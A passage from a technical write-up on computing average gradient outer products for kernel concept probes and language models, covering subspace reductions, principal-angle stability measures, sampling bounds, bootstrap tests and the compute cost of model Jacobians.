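The argument depends on the kernel. Some kernels in *xRFM* use distances that sum powers of the coordinate differences other than squares, and their gradients can leave S. Gradients can also leave S when Beaglehole and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the AGOP, an option they include in their tuning. In both cases, rotating the data changes the result.

Zhu and colleagues use inner-product kernels of the form g(xᵀMx′/d), and Tomàs and colleagues use the quadratic kernel (xᵀMx′)² and a Gaussian kernel. The gradient of an inner-product kernel with respect to x is a multiple of Mx′. The gradients therefore lie in the span of the training points themselves, which has at most n dimensions. The activations must therefore not be centred.

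Validation points need care in the first round. A new activation x usually has a component outside the subspace that contains the training points. If r is the length of that component and z = Qᵀ(x − x̄), then

‖x − xᵢ‖² = ‖z − zᵢ‖² + r².

The extra term is the same for every training point, but omitting it makes all the kernel values too large. The omitted term can be large. If activations varied equally in all 8,192 directions, 499 coordinates would capture only about 6% of a new point's squared distance from the mean. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the coordinates probably capture a larger share. From the second round on, M maps the outside component to zero, so r no longer matters. A program that picks the best round on validation data should store r² for each validation point, or its score for the first round will be wrong.

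Averaging gradients over points outside the training set can add dimensions. In the first round, the gradient at a new point x is a combination of the differences x − xⱼ, which need not lie in S. With m extra points, the reduction still works if Q spans the differences among all n + m points, so the loop runs in at most n + m − 1 coordinates. For inner-product kernels, the extra points add no dimensions, because the gradient at any x is a combination of the vectors Mxⱼ.

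Zhu and colleagues replace G by G + ηI so that directions with little weight in the AGOP don't disappear, and then rescale the matrix to have trace d. This gives M full rank, but the loop can still run in reduced coordinates because ηI maps S into itself. The matrix acts as H + ηI on S and multiplies everything perpendicular to S by η, so M still has a compact description. For kernels based on distance, the r² term now matters in every round, with M's weight outside S as its coefficient. The trace must also count all d coordinates, so it is tr(H) + ηd. A program that used k instead could make M too small by a factor of up to d/k, which is about 16 in the running example.

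The loop can also start from a matrix M₀ other than the identity. The first gradients then lie in the image of S under M₀, which still has at most n − 1 dimensions.

### Thin factors of M

A program can also stay in the original coordinates and store M as a product. With M = G, let B = J/√n, so that M = BᵀB. The distance becomes

‖x − z‖_M = ‖Bx − Bz‖,

the ordinary distance between two vectors with n entries each. Computing it takes no eigendecomposition. The next gradient matrix is (W − D)(XBᵀ)B, and multiplying from left to right keeps every intermediate array at n-by-n.

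Multiplying the data by J/√n gives the same distances as multiplying it by G^(1/2), so the matrix square root is unnecessary. This applies to both *Aggregate and conquer* and *xRFM* with exponent 1/2.

Other powers require the thin singular value decomposition, which writes J/√n as UΣVᵀ. U and V have orthonormal columns, and Σ is diagonal with at most n positive entries, the singular values. Then G = VΣ²Vᵀ, so Gˢ = VΣ²ˢVᵀ, and the factor is B = ΣˢVᵀ. For example, if the distance uses the square root of G, then B = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ. A standard algorithm takes about 6n²d + 20n³ operations, or about 15 billion with n = 500 and d = 8,192. It works on J directly, which avoids the precision lost in forming JJᵀ. It also avoids the thousands of spurious small eigenvalues that add noise to the dense version.

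| Route, with n = 500 and d = 8,192 | Operations per round, M = G | Operations per round, fractional power | Memory for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 142 billion | 6,190 billion | 268 MB |
| Thin factor | 8.7 billion | 24 billion | 16 MB |
| Reduced coordinates, after finding Q | 1.0 billion | 2.4 billion | 1 MB |

Reduced coordinates are better when many settings share the same prompts. A thin factor suits a single run and is also convenient for saving a fitted probe, because it applies directly to new activations.

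### Linear recursive feature machines

In *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy avoid singular value decompositions in a different way. Each input is a matrix A, and its label is the inner product of A with an unknown low-rank matrix. In matrix completion, their main test, each label is one entry of the unknown matrix, and the task is to fill in the rest.

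Their predictor is the inner product of AM with a weight matrix W. An ordinary AGOP of this single-output predictor would have rank one. They therefore treat the rows of A as separate inputs that share one M and also average over the rows, which gives MWᵀWM. The next M is this matrix raised to the power α.

The fit picks the smallest W that matches all the labels. That W has the form CM, where C is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the weights solve a linear system that involves M only through M². With α = 1/2, the update is

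new M² = MWᵀWM = M²CᵀCM².

A program can therefore keep M² and update it by multiplication, without taking a root. This works whenever α is a multiple of 1/2, because the new M² is then an integer power of MWᵀWM. With α = 1/4, the new M² would be the square root of MWᵀWM, and Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy have no decomposition-free version for that power.

In matrix completion, α = 1/2, the power that takes less compute, also needed the fewest observed entries to reach a low test error. In sparse linear regression without noise, α = 1/4 did best. M is diagonal in that setting, so any power takes only d scalar operations. These accuracy results are for linear predictors and don't establish which power suits a kernel probe.

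This method removes the decomposition but keeps the square matrix, so the number of operations per round is still cubic in the number of columns. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix of rank 10 with one million observed entries, the method reached a test error below 10⁻³ in 559 seconds on a 12 GB GPU. A three-layer linear network took 1,779 seconds and a two-layer one took 5,095. The program also solves for each row of W separately, which greatly reduces the work when most entries are missing, so these times do not isolate the gain from avoiding decompositions.

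When n is far larger than d, a linear RFM can avoid storing all n examples, though it still needs d-by-d matrices. In each round, the method in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) fits a ridge regression with p outputs, adds εI to the AGOP and takes a fourth root. If the columns of X and Y are now the inputs and labels, the whole run depends on the data only through XXᵀ/n and YXᵀ/n. A program can accumulate both matrices in one pass and then discard the data. Memory grows as d² + pd, and no later step depends on n.

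They ran this with d = 20,000 and about a billion training pairs, on web text and on gene-expression data. The pass over the data took 2.0 hours for the text and 8.5 hours for the gene-expression data on 16 CPU cores, and ten updates took 1.5 minutes on an A100. That is nine seconds per update, close to the earlier memory-traffic estimate of seven seconds for one dense eigendecomposition at this width. The method does not carry over to kernel probes. As Cheng and colleagues note, a nonlinear predictor's gradient depends on the input, so two fixed matrices generally no longer determine the run.

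### Where the saving ends

With c outputs, J has nc rows, so the Gram matrix is nc-by-nc. The dense and Gram routes take the same number of operations to form and decompose their matrices when nc = d. When nc exceeds d, G is the smaller matrix and the Gram route saves no operations.

Each example contributes one gradient per output, so having several outputs can quickly reduce the computation saved by using the Gram matrix. For HaluEval-Wild, a benchmark that sorts queries into six classes, Beaglehole and colleagues train on 550 examples, which gives 3,300 gradients. At width 4,096, the eigendecomposition of the Gram matrix then takes about half as many operations as that of G.

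A kernel RFM avoids this problem because the gradients of all its outputs lie in the same subspace S, so only n − 1 has to stay below d, however many outputs there are. In reduced coordinates, the six-class probe has a 549-by-549 AGOP, whose eigendecomposition takes over 200 times fewer operations than that of the Gram matrix. The gradients of other nonlinear probes, such as small neural networks, are not generally guaranteed to share such a subspace, so for those probes nc has to stay below d.

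Larger datasets exceed either limit. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, Beaglehole and colleagues train on 12,051 examples, about three times the width of an 8B model. A probe trained on every token of 400 prompts of 50 tokens each would have 20,000 training points. At such sizes, a kernel probe needs either the full d-by-d matrix or an approximation of it.

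## How is the distortion of a recovered subspace measured, and how much comes from sampling alone?

Using a different set of prompts or an approximate algorithm changes the concept vectors slightly. If the approximation changes them much less than new prompts would, its error hardly matters. Checking this requires a measure of how much a set of eigenvectors has changed.

### Principal angles

The angle θ between two unit eigenvectors u and v satisfies cos θ = |uᵀv|, where the absolute value is needed because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. Comparing several eigenvectors one at a time can mislead, because different vectors can span the same subspace. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the same plane as (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, but each vector in one pair is 45 degrees from both vectors in the other.

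Principal angles compare the subspaces themselves. Let V and V̂ be d-by-k matrices whose orthonormal columns span the two subspaces. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, define the principal angles as the k angles whose cosines are the singular values of V̂ᵀV. The smallest is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The next is the smallest such angle when both vectors must be perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The largest angle is zero only if the subspaces coincide.

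Suppose V has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and V̂ has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Then V̂ᵀV is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.8, so the principal angles are 0 and 36.9 degrees. The first angle is 0 because both planes contain (1, 0, 0), and the second is the angle between the remaining columns.

The projection matrix P = VVᵀ gives the same information. It maps every vector to the nearest point in the subspace and doesn't depend on which orthonormal basis is used for V. In the example, P̂ − P has eigenvalues 0.6, −0.6 and 0. Its operator norm, the largest absolute value of these eigenvalues, is therefore 0.6, the sine of 36.9 degrees. For two subspaces of equal dimension, this norm always equals the sine of the largest principal angle.

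A program can compute the angles between the subspaces without forming the d-by-d projections, because their cosines are the singular values of the k-by-k matrix V̂ᵀV. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the cosine of an angle below a few hundredths of a degree rounds to 1. The singular values of V̂ − VVᵀV̂ are the sines of the same angles, and they stay accurate when the angles are small.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance. But a vector with that cosine is still 60 degrees from the original direction, and three quarters of its squared length is orthogonal to it.

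### From an error in the matrix to an angle

Let G be the exact matrix, with eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, and let Ĝ be an approximation to it. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds the rotation of an eigenvector by the size of Ĝ − G divided by an eigengap. In the form that Yu and colleagues prove, the angle θ between the j-th eigenvectors satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĝ − G‖ / min(μⱼ₋₁ − μⱼ, μⱼ − μⱼ₊₁),

where the norm is the operator norm, and only the second gap counts when j = 1. The original theorem of 1970 uses gaps between the eigenvalues of one matrix and those of the other. This version uses the gaps of one matrix only. Either matrix can play the part of G, so someone who has computed only Ĝ can use its eigengaps.

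For the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors, *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the corresponding bound, which is that the sine of the largest principal angle is at most 2‖Ĝ − G‖/(μₖ − μₖ₊₁). This bound doesn't depend on the gaps among the first k eigenvalues.

The table applies both bounds to a matrix with eigenvalues 1, 0.3 and 0.25, with all others zero, and an error of norm 0.05.

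| What is compared | Relevant eigengap | Bound on the sine | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eigenvector | 0.7 | 0.14 | 8.2° |
| Second eigenvector | 0.05 | 2 | No limit |
| Top two together | 0.05 | 2 | No limit |
| Top three together | 0.25 | 0.4 | 23.6° |

A sine is never above 1, so a bound of 2 allows any angle, and a rotation of 90 degrees can occur. Suppose the error lowers the second eigenvalue from 0.30 to 0.27 and raises the third from 0.25 to 0.28, leaving the eigenvectors unchanged. The two eigenvectors swap ranks, so the new second eigenvector is perpendicular to the old one. One direction of the top-two subspace has also turned by 90 degrees, while the span of the top three is unchanged.

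The subspace spanned by a probe's concept vectors can therefore be stable even if no single vector after the first is reproducible. A classifier that can combine the scores freely may be unaffected. Steering along the second eigenvector alone is riskier, because a slightly different matrix could give a completely different vector.

The bound is a worst case. Yu and colleagues give an example with small angles in which the bound is exactly twice the true sine. For the first eigenvector in the table, the original theorem gives a bound of 4.4 degrees rather than 8.2, because its denominator is at least 0.65 and its numerator has no factor of 2.

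In *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, Constantine and Gleich used quadratic functions of ten variables to test how eigengaps affect subspace estimates, with 28 gradients per function. When the largest gap lay between the third and fourth eigenvalues, the estimate of the three-dimensional subspace was more accurate than those of the one- and two-dimensional subspaces. They recommend choosing the dimension k so that a large gap follows the kth eigenvalue. The usual rule for principal component analysis, which keeps enough eigenvectors to reach some share of the eigenvalue total, can cut between two nearly equal eigenvalues.

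### Averaging too few gradients

Three kinds of error can make a computed AGOP differ from the one a researcher wants. Sampling error comes from averaging a given predictor's gradients over too few points. Fitting error comes from the difference between the predictor's gradients and those of the true relationship between activations and labels. Numerical error comes from replacing an exact computation with an approximation that takes less computation, such as a sketch or a Nyström kernel. Each approximation needs its own bound on ‖Ĝ − G‖, which the Davis–Kahan theorem converts into a bound on the angle between the subspaces.

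For sampling error, Holodnak, Ipsen and Smith (2018), in *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces*, give an explicit sample size. Suppose no gradient is longer than L and the points are independent. Then ‖Ĝ − G‖ ≤ εμ₁ with probability at least 1 − q if

n ≥ (8/(3ε²)) · (L²/μ₁) · ln(4R/q).

Here G is the average over the whole population of activations, Ĝ is the average over n of them, and ε is below 1. The effective rank R is the sum of the eigenvalues of G divided by the largest. It equals 1 if f varies along only one direction, and d if f is equally sensitive to every direction.

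This formula does not contain the width d, whereas the corresponding bound in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* contains log d and an unspecified constant. The effective rank R appears inside the logarithm and also sets a minimum for the factor in front, L²/μ₁. The sum of the eigenvalues is the average squared length of a gradient, which cannot exceed L², so L²/μ₁ is at least R. The required n therefore grows at least in proportion to R. It also grows with the square of the longest gradient's length, so a single possible prompt whose gradient is three times as long as all the others multiplies the required n by nine.

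In the example with eigenvalues 1, 0.3 and 0.25, the effective rank is 1.55. If all gradients have the same length, which is the best case, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 8,000 gradients. With an effective rank of 100 and the same largest eigenvalue, it takes about 960,000.

Actual errors can be much smaller than these guarantees. Suppose every gradient has entries ±1, ±0.55 and ±0.5, with independent random signs, and zeros elsewhere. This gives the same three eigenvalues. For 400 gradients, the theorem behind the formula guarantees only that the error is below 0.20, which allows the first eigenvector to turn by up to 35 degrees. A direct calculation gives a typical error of about 0.04, with the first eigenvector typically turning by about 3 degrees and the second by about 14 degrees. The span of the top three doesn't move, because every gradient lies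 in it.

Constantine and Gleich suggest a much smaller number for practical use: αk·ln d gradients to estimate the first k eigenvalues at width d, with α between 2 and 10. For three eigenvalues at width 4,096, this is between 50 and 250 gradients. This is a heuristic, and weak directions may need more. Their bound on the number of gradients needed to estimate the k-th eigenvalue to a fixed relative accuracy grows with (μ₁/μₖ)², so an eigenvalue one tenth as large as the first could need 100 times as many.

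These results assume that the averaging points are independent of the predictor. An RFM averages gradients over the points it was trained on, so the guarantees don't apply to it. The guarantees do apply if a researcher fits the probe on one set of prompts and averages its gradients over another.

More samples also do not remove errors in the gradients themselves. If every computed gradient is within distance e of the correct one, *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* bounds the resulting error in G by e(e + 2L). With gradient errors of 1% of L, the bound in the running example is 0.031, and an error that large could turn the first eigenvector by up to 5 degrees. In one of the quadratic tests, gradients from coarse finite differences produced a large eigengap where the exact matrix had none.

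### A predictor that differs from the true function

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct theory of fitting error for kernel probes. Their theorem, introduced earlier, concerns a polynomial target that depends on r directions of inputs with random ±1 coordinates. If the part of degree p or less already involves all r directions, the AGOP of a single fit can recover them before the predictions become accurate. The theorem has three further conditions:

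- The number of directions r and the degree of the polynomial stay fixed as d grows. The labels may contain Gaussian noise.
- The kernel is a sufficiently smooth function of the dot product xᵀx′/d. Gaussian kernels qualify because all ±1 vectors have the same length, but the Laplace kernel does not, because of its sharp peak.
- The relevant subspace isn't concentrated on too few coordinates.

With n = d^(p+δ) samples at width d, the error in the AGOP shrinks roughly like the larger of d^(−δ/2) and d^(−(1−δ)/2). The best rate is d^(−1/4), at δ = 1/2. At width 4,096, that rate gives an error of 1/8, ignoring constants, and requires 262,144 samples when p = 1.

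Under this theorem, recovering two or more directions from a single-output probe requires many more samples than recovering one. A function's terms of degree at most one form a linear function, whose gradient is constant, so the AGOP of that part has rank one. Recovering more directions therefore requires p ≥ 2, which means n must exceed d², or about 16.8 million samples at width 4,096.

The simulations use d = 100 and two targets. One adds a fourth-degree polynomial to a linear term in a single direction. The other is z₁z₂ + (z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1)/2, where z₁ and z₂ are the input's coordinates along two relevant directions. Zhu and colleagues set n to various powers of d and averaged ten trials. As n grew, the largest principal angle after the first fit became small while the test error remained relatively large. Up to five rounds of RFM then reduced both. Results were similar with the Laplace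 kernel and with relevant directions that each involved only about four coordinates, although the theorem covers neither case. The theorem's conditions on the kernel and on coordinates may therefore be stricter than necessary.

The condition on the inputs is harder to ignore. All the simulations used random ±1 vectors or standard Gaussian vectors, which are isotropic, meaning they have the same variance in every direction. Language model activations are far from isotropic, because prompts differ in much more than the concept.

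Unequal input variances can bias the recovered direction. For example, let y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with variances 100 and 0.01. With many samples, ridge regression that minimises the mean squared error plus the squared length of the weight vector gives weights of 0.99 on x₁ and 0.0099 on x₂. The true gradient is (1, 1), so the fitted gradient is about 44 degrees off. The fitted gradient is the same at every point, so averaging over more points does not change it.

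Whitening rescales the activations to unit variance in every direction, with the aim of meeting the theorem's assumptions. When n is below d, it generally puts all training activations at exactly the same distance from one another, so a kernel based on distance cannot distinguish similar prompts from dissimilar ones. Even with isotropic data, the theorem covers only the first round of an RFM, because reweighting by the AGOP undoes the isotropy. Zhu and colleagues conjecture how many samples the second fit needs.

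With very few prompts, the gradients may reflect the activations more than the concept. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study datasets so sparse that a classifier can adjust its loss on each training point independently. They prove that, under a limit on the classifier's slope and offset at each training point, training loss is lowest when the gradient at each point is parallel to that point. Here each training point is an activation x. If the ratio of gradient length to activation length is similar across points, the AGOP is close to a multiple of the average of xxᵀ, and its top eigenvectors are the principal components of the uncentred activations, regardless of the labels.

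In experiments with image classifiers, Walker and colleagues found that this alignment decreased with more data augmentation and increased with network size. Their theorem doesn't apply to a Laplace-kernel probe, whose gradients are combinations of differences between training points, but it is still a reason to compare concept vectors with the principal components before interpreting them.

### Measuring the variation between training sets

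The theory doesn't cover probes on real activations, so the variation has to be measured by experiment. The standard tool is the bootstrap, which draws n items with replacement from the original n and repeats the analysis on the new sample. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* applies it to gradients. It keeps the predictor fixed, resamples the gradients, and computes the distance between the new subspace and the original, repeating these steps 100 to 10,000 times. This takes little computation, but it measures only sampling error. *Exploiting Active Subspaces to Quantify Uncertainty in the Numerical Simulation* (2014), a study of a scramjet engine, resamples the data and refits the model each time. A concept probe needs this second version, because different prompts would also produce a different predictor.

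For an RFM, the test has four steps.

1. Fit the exact algorithm to all n prompts and keep its top k eigenvectors, with k chosen at an eigengap.
2. Resample the prompts, rerun every round of the RFM, and record the largest principal angle to the subspace from step 1. Repeat this about 100 times.
3. Fit the approximate algorithm to the original prompts and record its largest angle to the same subspace.
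4. Compare the angle from step 3 with the median angle from step 2.

An approximation is good enough if the angle it introduces is well below the median angle from resampling. Small errors in unrelated directions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If resampling turns the subspace by 15 degrees, an approximation error one third as large, 5 degrees, raises the total to only about 15.8 degrees, an increase of about 5%. If the approximation error is always in the same direction as the sampling error, the total is 20 degrees, so a cautious researcher may prefer an approximation error of one tenth of the resampling angle.

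The test takes little compute when n is much smaller than d. Every bootstrap sample lies in the span of the original prompts, so all the refits can share the same n − 1 coordinates, and principal angles in these coordinates are the same as in the full space. With 400 prompts and M = G, 100 refits of eight rounds take about 4.8 × 10¹¹ operations in total, fewer than one dense eigendecomposition at width 4,096.

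Some details of resampling can distort the result. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, and because some prompts repeat, λ must be above zero. If validation data is used to select the best RFM round, the validation prompts should be set aside before resampling, or copies of the same prompt may end up in both the training and validation sets. Matched pairs of prompts should be kept together. Comparing fits to two disjoint halves of the data avoids repeated prompts, but each fit uses less data and both contain errors, so the angle between them is roughly twice the error of a fit to the full set.

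Published measurements of how much a single direction varies under resampling differ widely. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 bootstrap resamples to measure this for probe directions representing moral categories such as care and harm. The mean cosine with the full-data direction was between 0.74 and 0.80 in layers 0 to 5, or 37 to 42 degrees, and above 0.80 in layers 6 to 15. An approximation error of 5 degrees would be negligible compared with that sampling variation. In *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which studies a model of chemical structures, refitting the probes on 100 resamples gave median cosines close to 1 for nearly all properties, so the same 5-degree error could be larger than the sampling variation.

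*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors computed as the mean difference between paired activations at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. On most of 36 datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 pairs. But the 500 pairs included the smaller sets, which raises the cosine. If the noise is independent across pairs, a cosine of 0.95 in this comparison corresponds to about 0.86, or 31 degrees, between vectors from two separate sets of 150 pairs.

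*Neural FOXP2* (2026) defines a stability score for subspaces as one minus the average sine of the principal angles, averaged over resamples. This score can be high even when one of several directions is very unstable, so the largest angle is also worth reporting.

Less approximation error is tolerable as datasets grow, because sampling variation usually falls like 1/√n. Going from 400 prompts to the 12,051 examples that Beaglehole and colleagues use for HaluEval would reduce sampling variation by a factor of about 5.5. An approximation that passes the test on a small subset may therefore fail it on the full set, where exact computation is hardest.

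Resampling does not detect errors that recur in every sample. In the ridge example above, every resample would give nearly the same wrong direction. *Molecules Meet Language* warns that a stable direction may reflect a confounding variable. One partial check is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. If the resulting subspace is close to the original, the eigenvectors mostly describe how the activations vary, and their stability is not evidence that they represent the concept.

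## What changes when the gradients come from the language model itself?

Researchers can compute the AGOP of the language model itself as well as of a probe. Changing the residual stream at layer 20, for example, changes the predictions that the remaining layers compute from it. The leading eigenvectors of the model's AGOP at that layer are the directions in which a change affects those predictions most.

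The top eigenvectors of the two AGOPs can be orthogonal. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, where x₁ matches the label and the later layers depend only on x₂. The top eigenvector is then (1, 0) for the probe's AGOP and (0, 1) for the model's. Trained networks appear to contain directions that, like x₁, don't affect later layers. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) trained five small transformers on addition modulo 113 and inspected the first 25 principal components of each residual stream between the attention and MLP layers. By a rough count, 14 of these components had no visible effect on the next layer, though a probe could still use them.

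Computing the model's AGOP requires no labels, so the result concerns a particular concept only if the chosen output does. For example, a researcher could ask the model whether a request is harmful and use the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" as the output. (Logits are the scores, one per vocabulary token, that the model converts into probabilities.) This output is a single number, so each prompt gives one gradient, whereas the whole next-token prediction would give one for each vocabulary token.

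### Vector-Jacobian products

Let J now be the Jacobian for a single token, a c-by-d matrix whose rows are the gradients of the c outputs with respect to that token's activation. The model's AGOP is the average of JᵀJ over tokens.

Backpropagation takes a vector v with one weight per output and computes the vector-Jacobian product Jᵀv, which is the gradient of the weighted sum of the outputs. Setting one entry of v to 1 and the others to 0 gives one row of J, so computing all of J takes one backward pass per output. For Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that is 128,256 backward passes for each position.

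An exact identity reduces this number. The logits equal Uz, where z is the final d-dimensional vector after normalisation and U is a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. If J_z is the Jacobian of z, then J = UJ_z and

JᵀJ = J_zᵀ(UᵀU)J_z = (RJ_z)ᵀ(RJ_z),

where R is any d-by-d matrix with RᵀR = UᵀU. RJ_z has only d rows, so at width 8,192 it takes 8,192 backward passes. This is about 16 times fewer, but still far too many for a large sample of tokens.

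### Random output probes

A random choice of v makes one backward pass per token enough on average. Let v have mean zero and identity covariance, for instance independent entries of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

E[(Jᵀv)(Jᵀv)ᵀ] = Jᵀ E[vvᵀ] J = JᵀJ.

For example, let J have rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). With v = (1, 1) the backward pass returns (1, 2), and with v = (1, −1) it returns (1, −2). The off-diagonal entries of the two outer products are 2 and −2, so they cancel in the average, leaving the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, which is JᵀJ. Numerical analysts call v a random probe, which is unrelated to a probe trained on activations.

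This version of the AGOP weights changes in all logits equally, including those of tokens the model would almost never produce. Using a random vector with covariance C gives JᵀCJ instead, so we can choose C to weight the logits differently. If p is the vector of the model's token probabilities, setting C = diag(p) − ppᵀ gives the Fisher information matrix F. For a small change δ in the activation, ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

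To sample from this C, a program can draw a token y from the model's own prediction p and let v be the one-hot vector for y minus p. This v is the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the logits, so the program only has to backpropagate log p(y).

In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) multiply each log-probability by the square root of its probability, treating the square root as a constant, and backpropagate a few random combinations of the results. Each combination covers the whole distribution, so they don't need to sample tokens. They used 8 combinations for a task with 151 classes and 16 for a question-answering task over the full vocabulary. Their gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, but the same method works for activations.

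The estimate from one random vector has rank one, whatever the rank of JᵀJ, so its accuracy depends on averaging. Bushnaq and colleagues tested random vectors over a layer's outputs, found large errors even with as many vectors as outputs, and went back to computing every output's gradient. A flat spectrum could explain these errors. If JᵀJ is the d × d identity, an estimate from d Gaussian vectors has eigenvalues spread from about 0 to 4, although every true eigenvalue is 1. Their method also rescales activations by all the singular values, including small ones. A few leading eigenvectors followed by a large eigengap should be easier to estimate.

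For a fixed budget, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend adding data points rather than drawing more random vectors for existing ones. Their recommendation doesn't account for the forward pass that each new data point requires. Suppose a forward pass takes as much computation as a backward pass, and JᵀJ has 100 equal nonzero eigenvalues at each token. Then, for Gaussian vectors, the total squared error in G for a given amount of computation is smallest with ten or more vectors per token.

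### Effects on later positions

Attention lets the activation at one position affect the predictions at all later positions, so the Jacobian has a block Jₛₜ for each output position s and activation position t, with s at or after t. A researcher has to decide which blocks to include, and whether to add the gradients before taking an outer product or take the outer product of each gradient and add the results.

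| What the researcher changes | Which outputs count | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| The activation at the last token | The next-token prediction there | Take the outer product of the gradient at the last token |
| The activation at any one token | All predictions from that token onwards | Use independent random vectors at all output positions, then average the outer products over activation positions |
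| The activations at all tokens, by the same vector | All predictions | Use the same random vectors, but sum the gradients over activation positions before taking the outer product |

The first choice matches the last-token probes in *Aggregate and conquer*, but it gives only one gradient per prompt. The third matches that paper's steering method.

The random vectors at different output positions must be independent, or an activation's effects on different predictions can cancel. Suppose an activation changes one later output with slope 3 and another with slope −3. Backpropagating the plain sum gives a gradient of 0. If each output is first multiplied by an independent random sign, the gradient is 0 half the time and ±6 otherwise, so its mean square is 18, which equals 3² + (−3)².

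Bushnaq and colleagues use this method for the sum over positions. Without it, a sequence of T tokens would require T times as many backward passes. They found that one set of random signs per sequence was enough. The method is exact for MLP layers, which do not mix positions. For attention layers, the added error was typically small compared with the error from using a finite dataset.

### The cost for a 70B model

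The table gives operation counts for Llama 3.1 70B, with d = 8,192 and one million tokens. The two Jacobian rows use random signs over positions, so the number of passes does not grow with sequence length.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| One backward pass to the activations | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| All rows of RJ_z, 8,192 backward passes | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| All rows of J, 128,256 backward passes | 1.8 × 10²² |
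| Outer products for one layer | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Outer products for all 80 layers | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Eigendecomposition for one layer | 4.9 × 10¹² |

The backward pass takes about 1,000 times as many operations as the outer products for one layer. The ratio is the number of parameters divided by d², so it doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Computing the gradients is therefore the bottleneck, unlike with a probe on a few hundred prompts.

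These counts rest on several assumptions:

- The backward pass takes two operations per parameter per token. Training takes about four, because it also computes gradients for the weights, which the AGOP doesn't need.
- The gradients go back to the first layer. For an activation halfway up the model, the backward pass takes about half as many operations.
- The program keeps the intermediate activations from the forward pass. If memory is short and it recomputes them, this can add up to another 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.
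- The counts leave out the products between token positions inside attention. With sequences of 2,000 tokens, these add about 4% to the backward pass.

At 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about half the peak rate of an A100, one backward pass takes 16 minutes of GPU time. The 8,192 passes for RJ_z would take 88 days, and the passes for every logit would take 3.8 years.

One backward pass gives the gradients at every layer it goes through, which is enough to compute the AGOPs for all 80 layers. At 10 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, the outer products take 18 minutes, slightly longer than the backward pass. Multiplying 16-bit gradients and adding the products in 32-bit reduces the time to just over a minute.

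The exact shortcut through the Gram matrix does not help here, because n is now over 100 times d. For a million gradients, the Gram matrix would take 4 TB, and the gradients take 33 GB per layer. G takes 268 MB, and a program can add each batch's outer products to it and discard the gradients. Compressing the stream of gradients would save memory but hardly reduce the total computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues avoided random output vectors in their experiment on GPT-2 small, which has 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Collecting Jacobians between adjacent layers for 512,000 tokens took them around 24 GPU-hours on A100s. A single backward pass over the same tokens takes 8.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about nine seconds at 10 trillion operations per second. Most of the difference probably comes from computing a gradient for every output of every layer.

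### The gradient of the loss

The first cheaper substitute for the full Jacobian is the gradient of the training loss, which is minus the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. One backward pass per batch returns a separate gradient for every token's activation. (Weight gradients don't separate in this way, because all tokens share the weights.)

Backpropagating the loss is the same computation as sampling from the Fisher covariance, except that the token y comes from the text instead of the model. The average outer product of these gradients is called the empirical Fisher matrix. It would equal the average of F if the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the next token.

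The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher matrix can weight tokens very differently. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.99, the loss gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.01, 0.01). If it gave the correct token a probability of 0.1, the gradient is (−0.9, 0.9), and its outer product is 8,100 times as large. When y is sampled from the model instead, the expected outer product for the second prediction is only about 9 times as large as for the first. A few surprising tokens can therefore dominate the empirical Fisher matrix, and their large gradients also increase the number of samples needed for a stable subspace.

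Matena and Raffel similarly object that a loss gradient reflects only a narrow part of the predicted distribution and gives more weight to factors that affect the one token whose probability the loss measures. They also scale each example's Fisher matrix to the same size, because the largest ones usually come from atypical examples. Scaling activation gradients in the same way would limit the influence of outliers, but it would change G and possibly its eigenvectors.

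Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, use loss gradients to compress language models. They want to replace the activations x entering a linear layer with a projection Px onto fewer dimensions, while changing the loss as little as possible. If g is the loss gradient, the first-order change in the loss is gᵀ(I − P)x up to sign, and they aim to minimise its mean square. From 4,096 samples of web text, they estimate the covariances of the activations and of the gradients, and the cross-covariance between the two. They then choose P by solving an eigenvalue problem that combines all three. For wide layers, they first compress the data with random projections.

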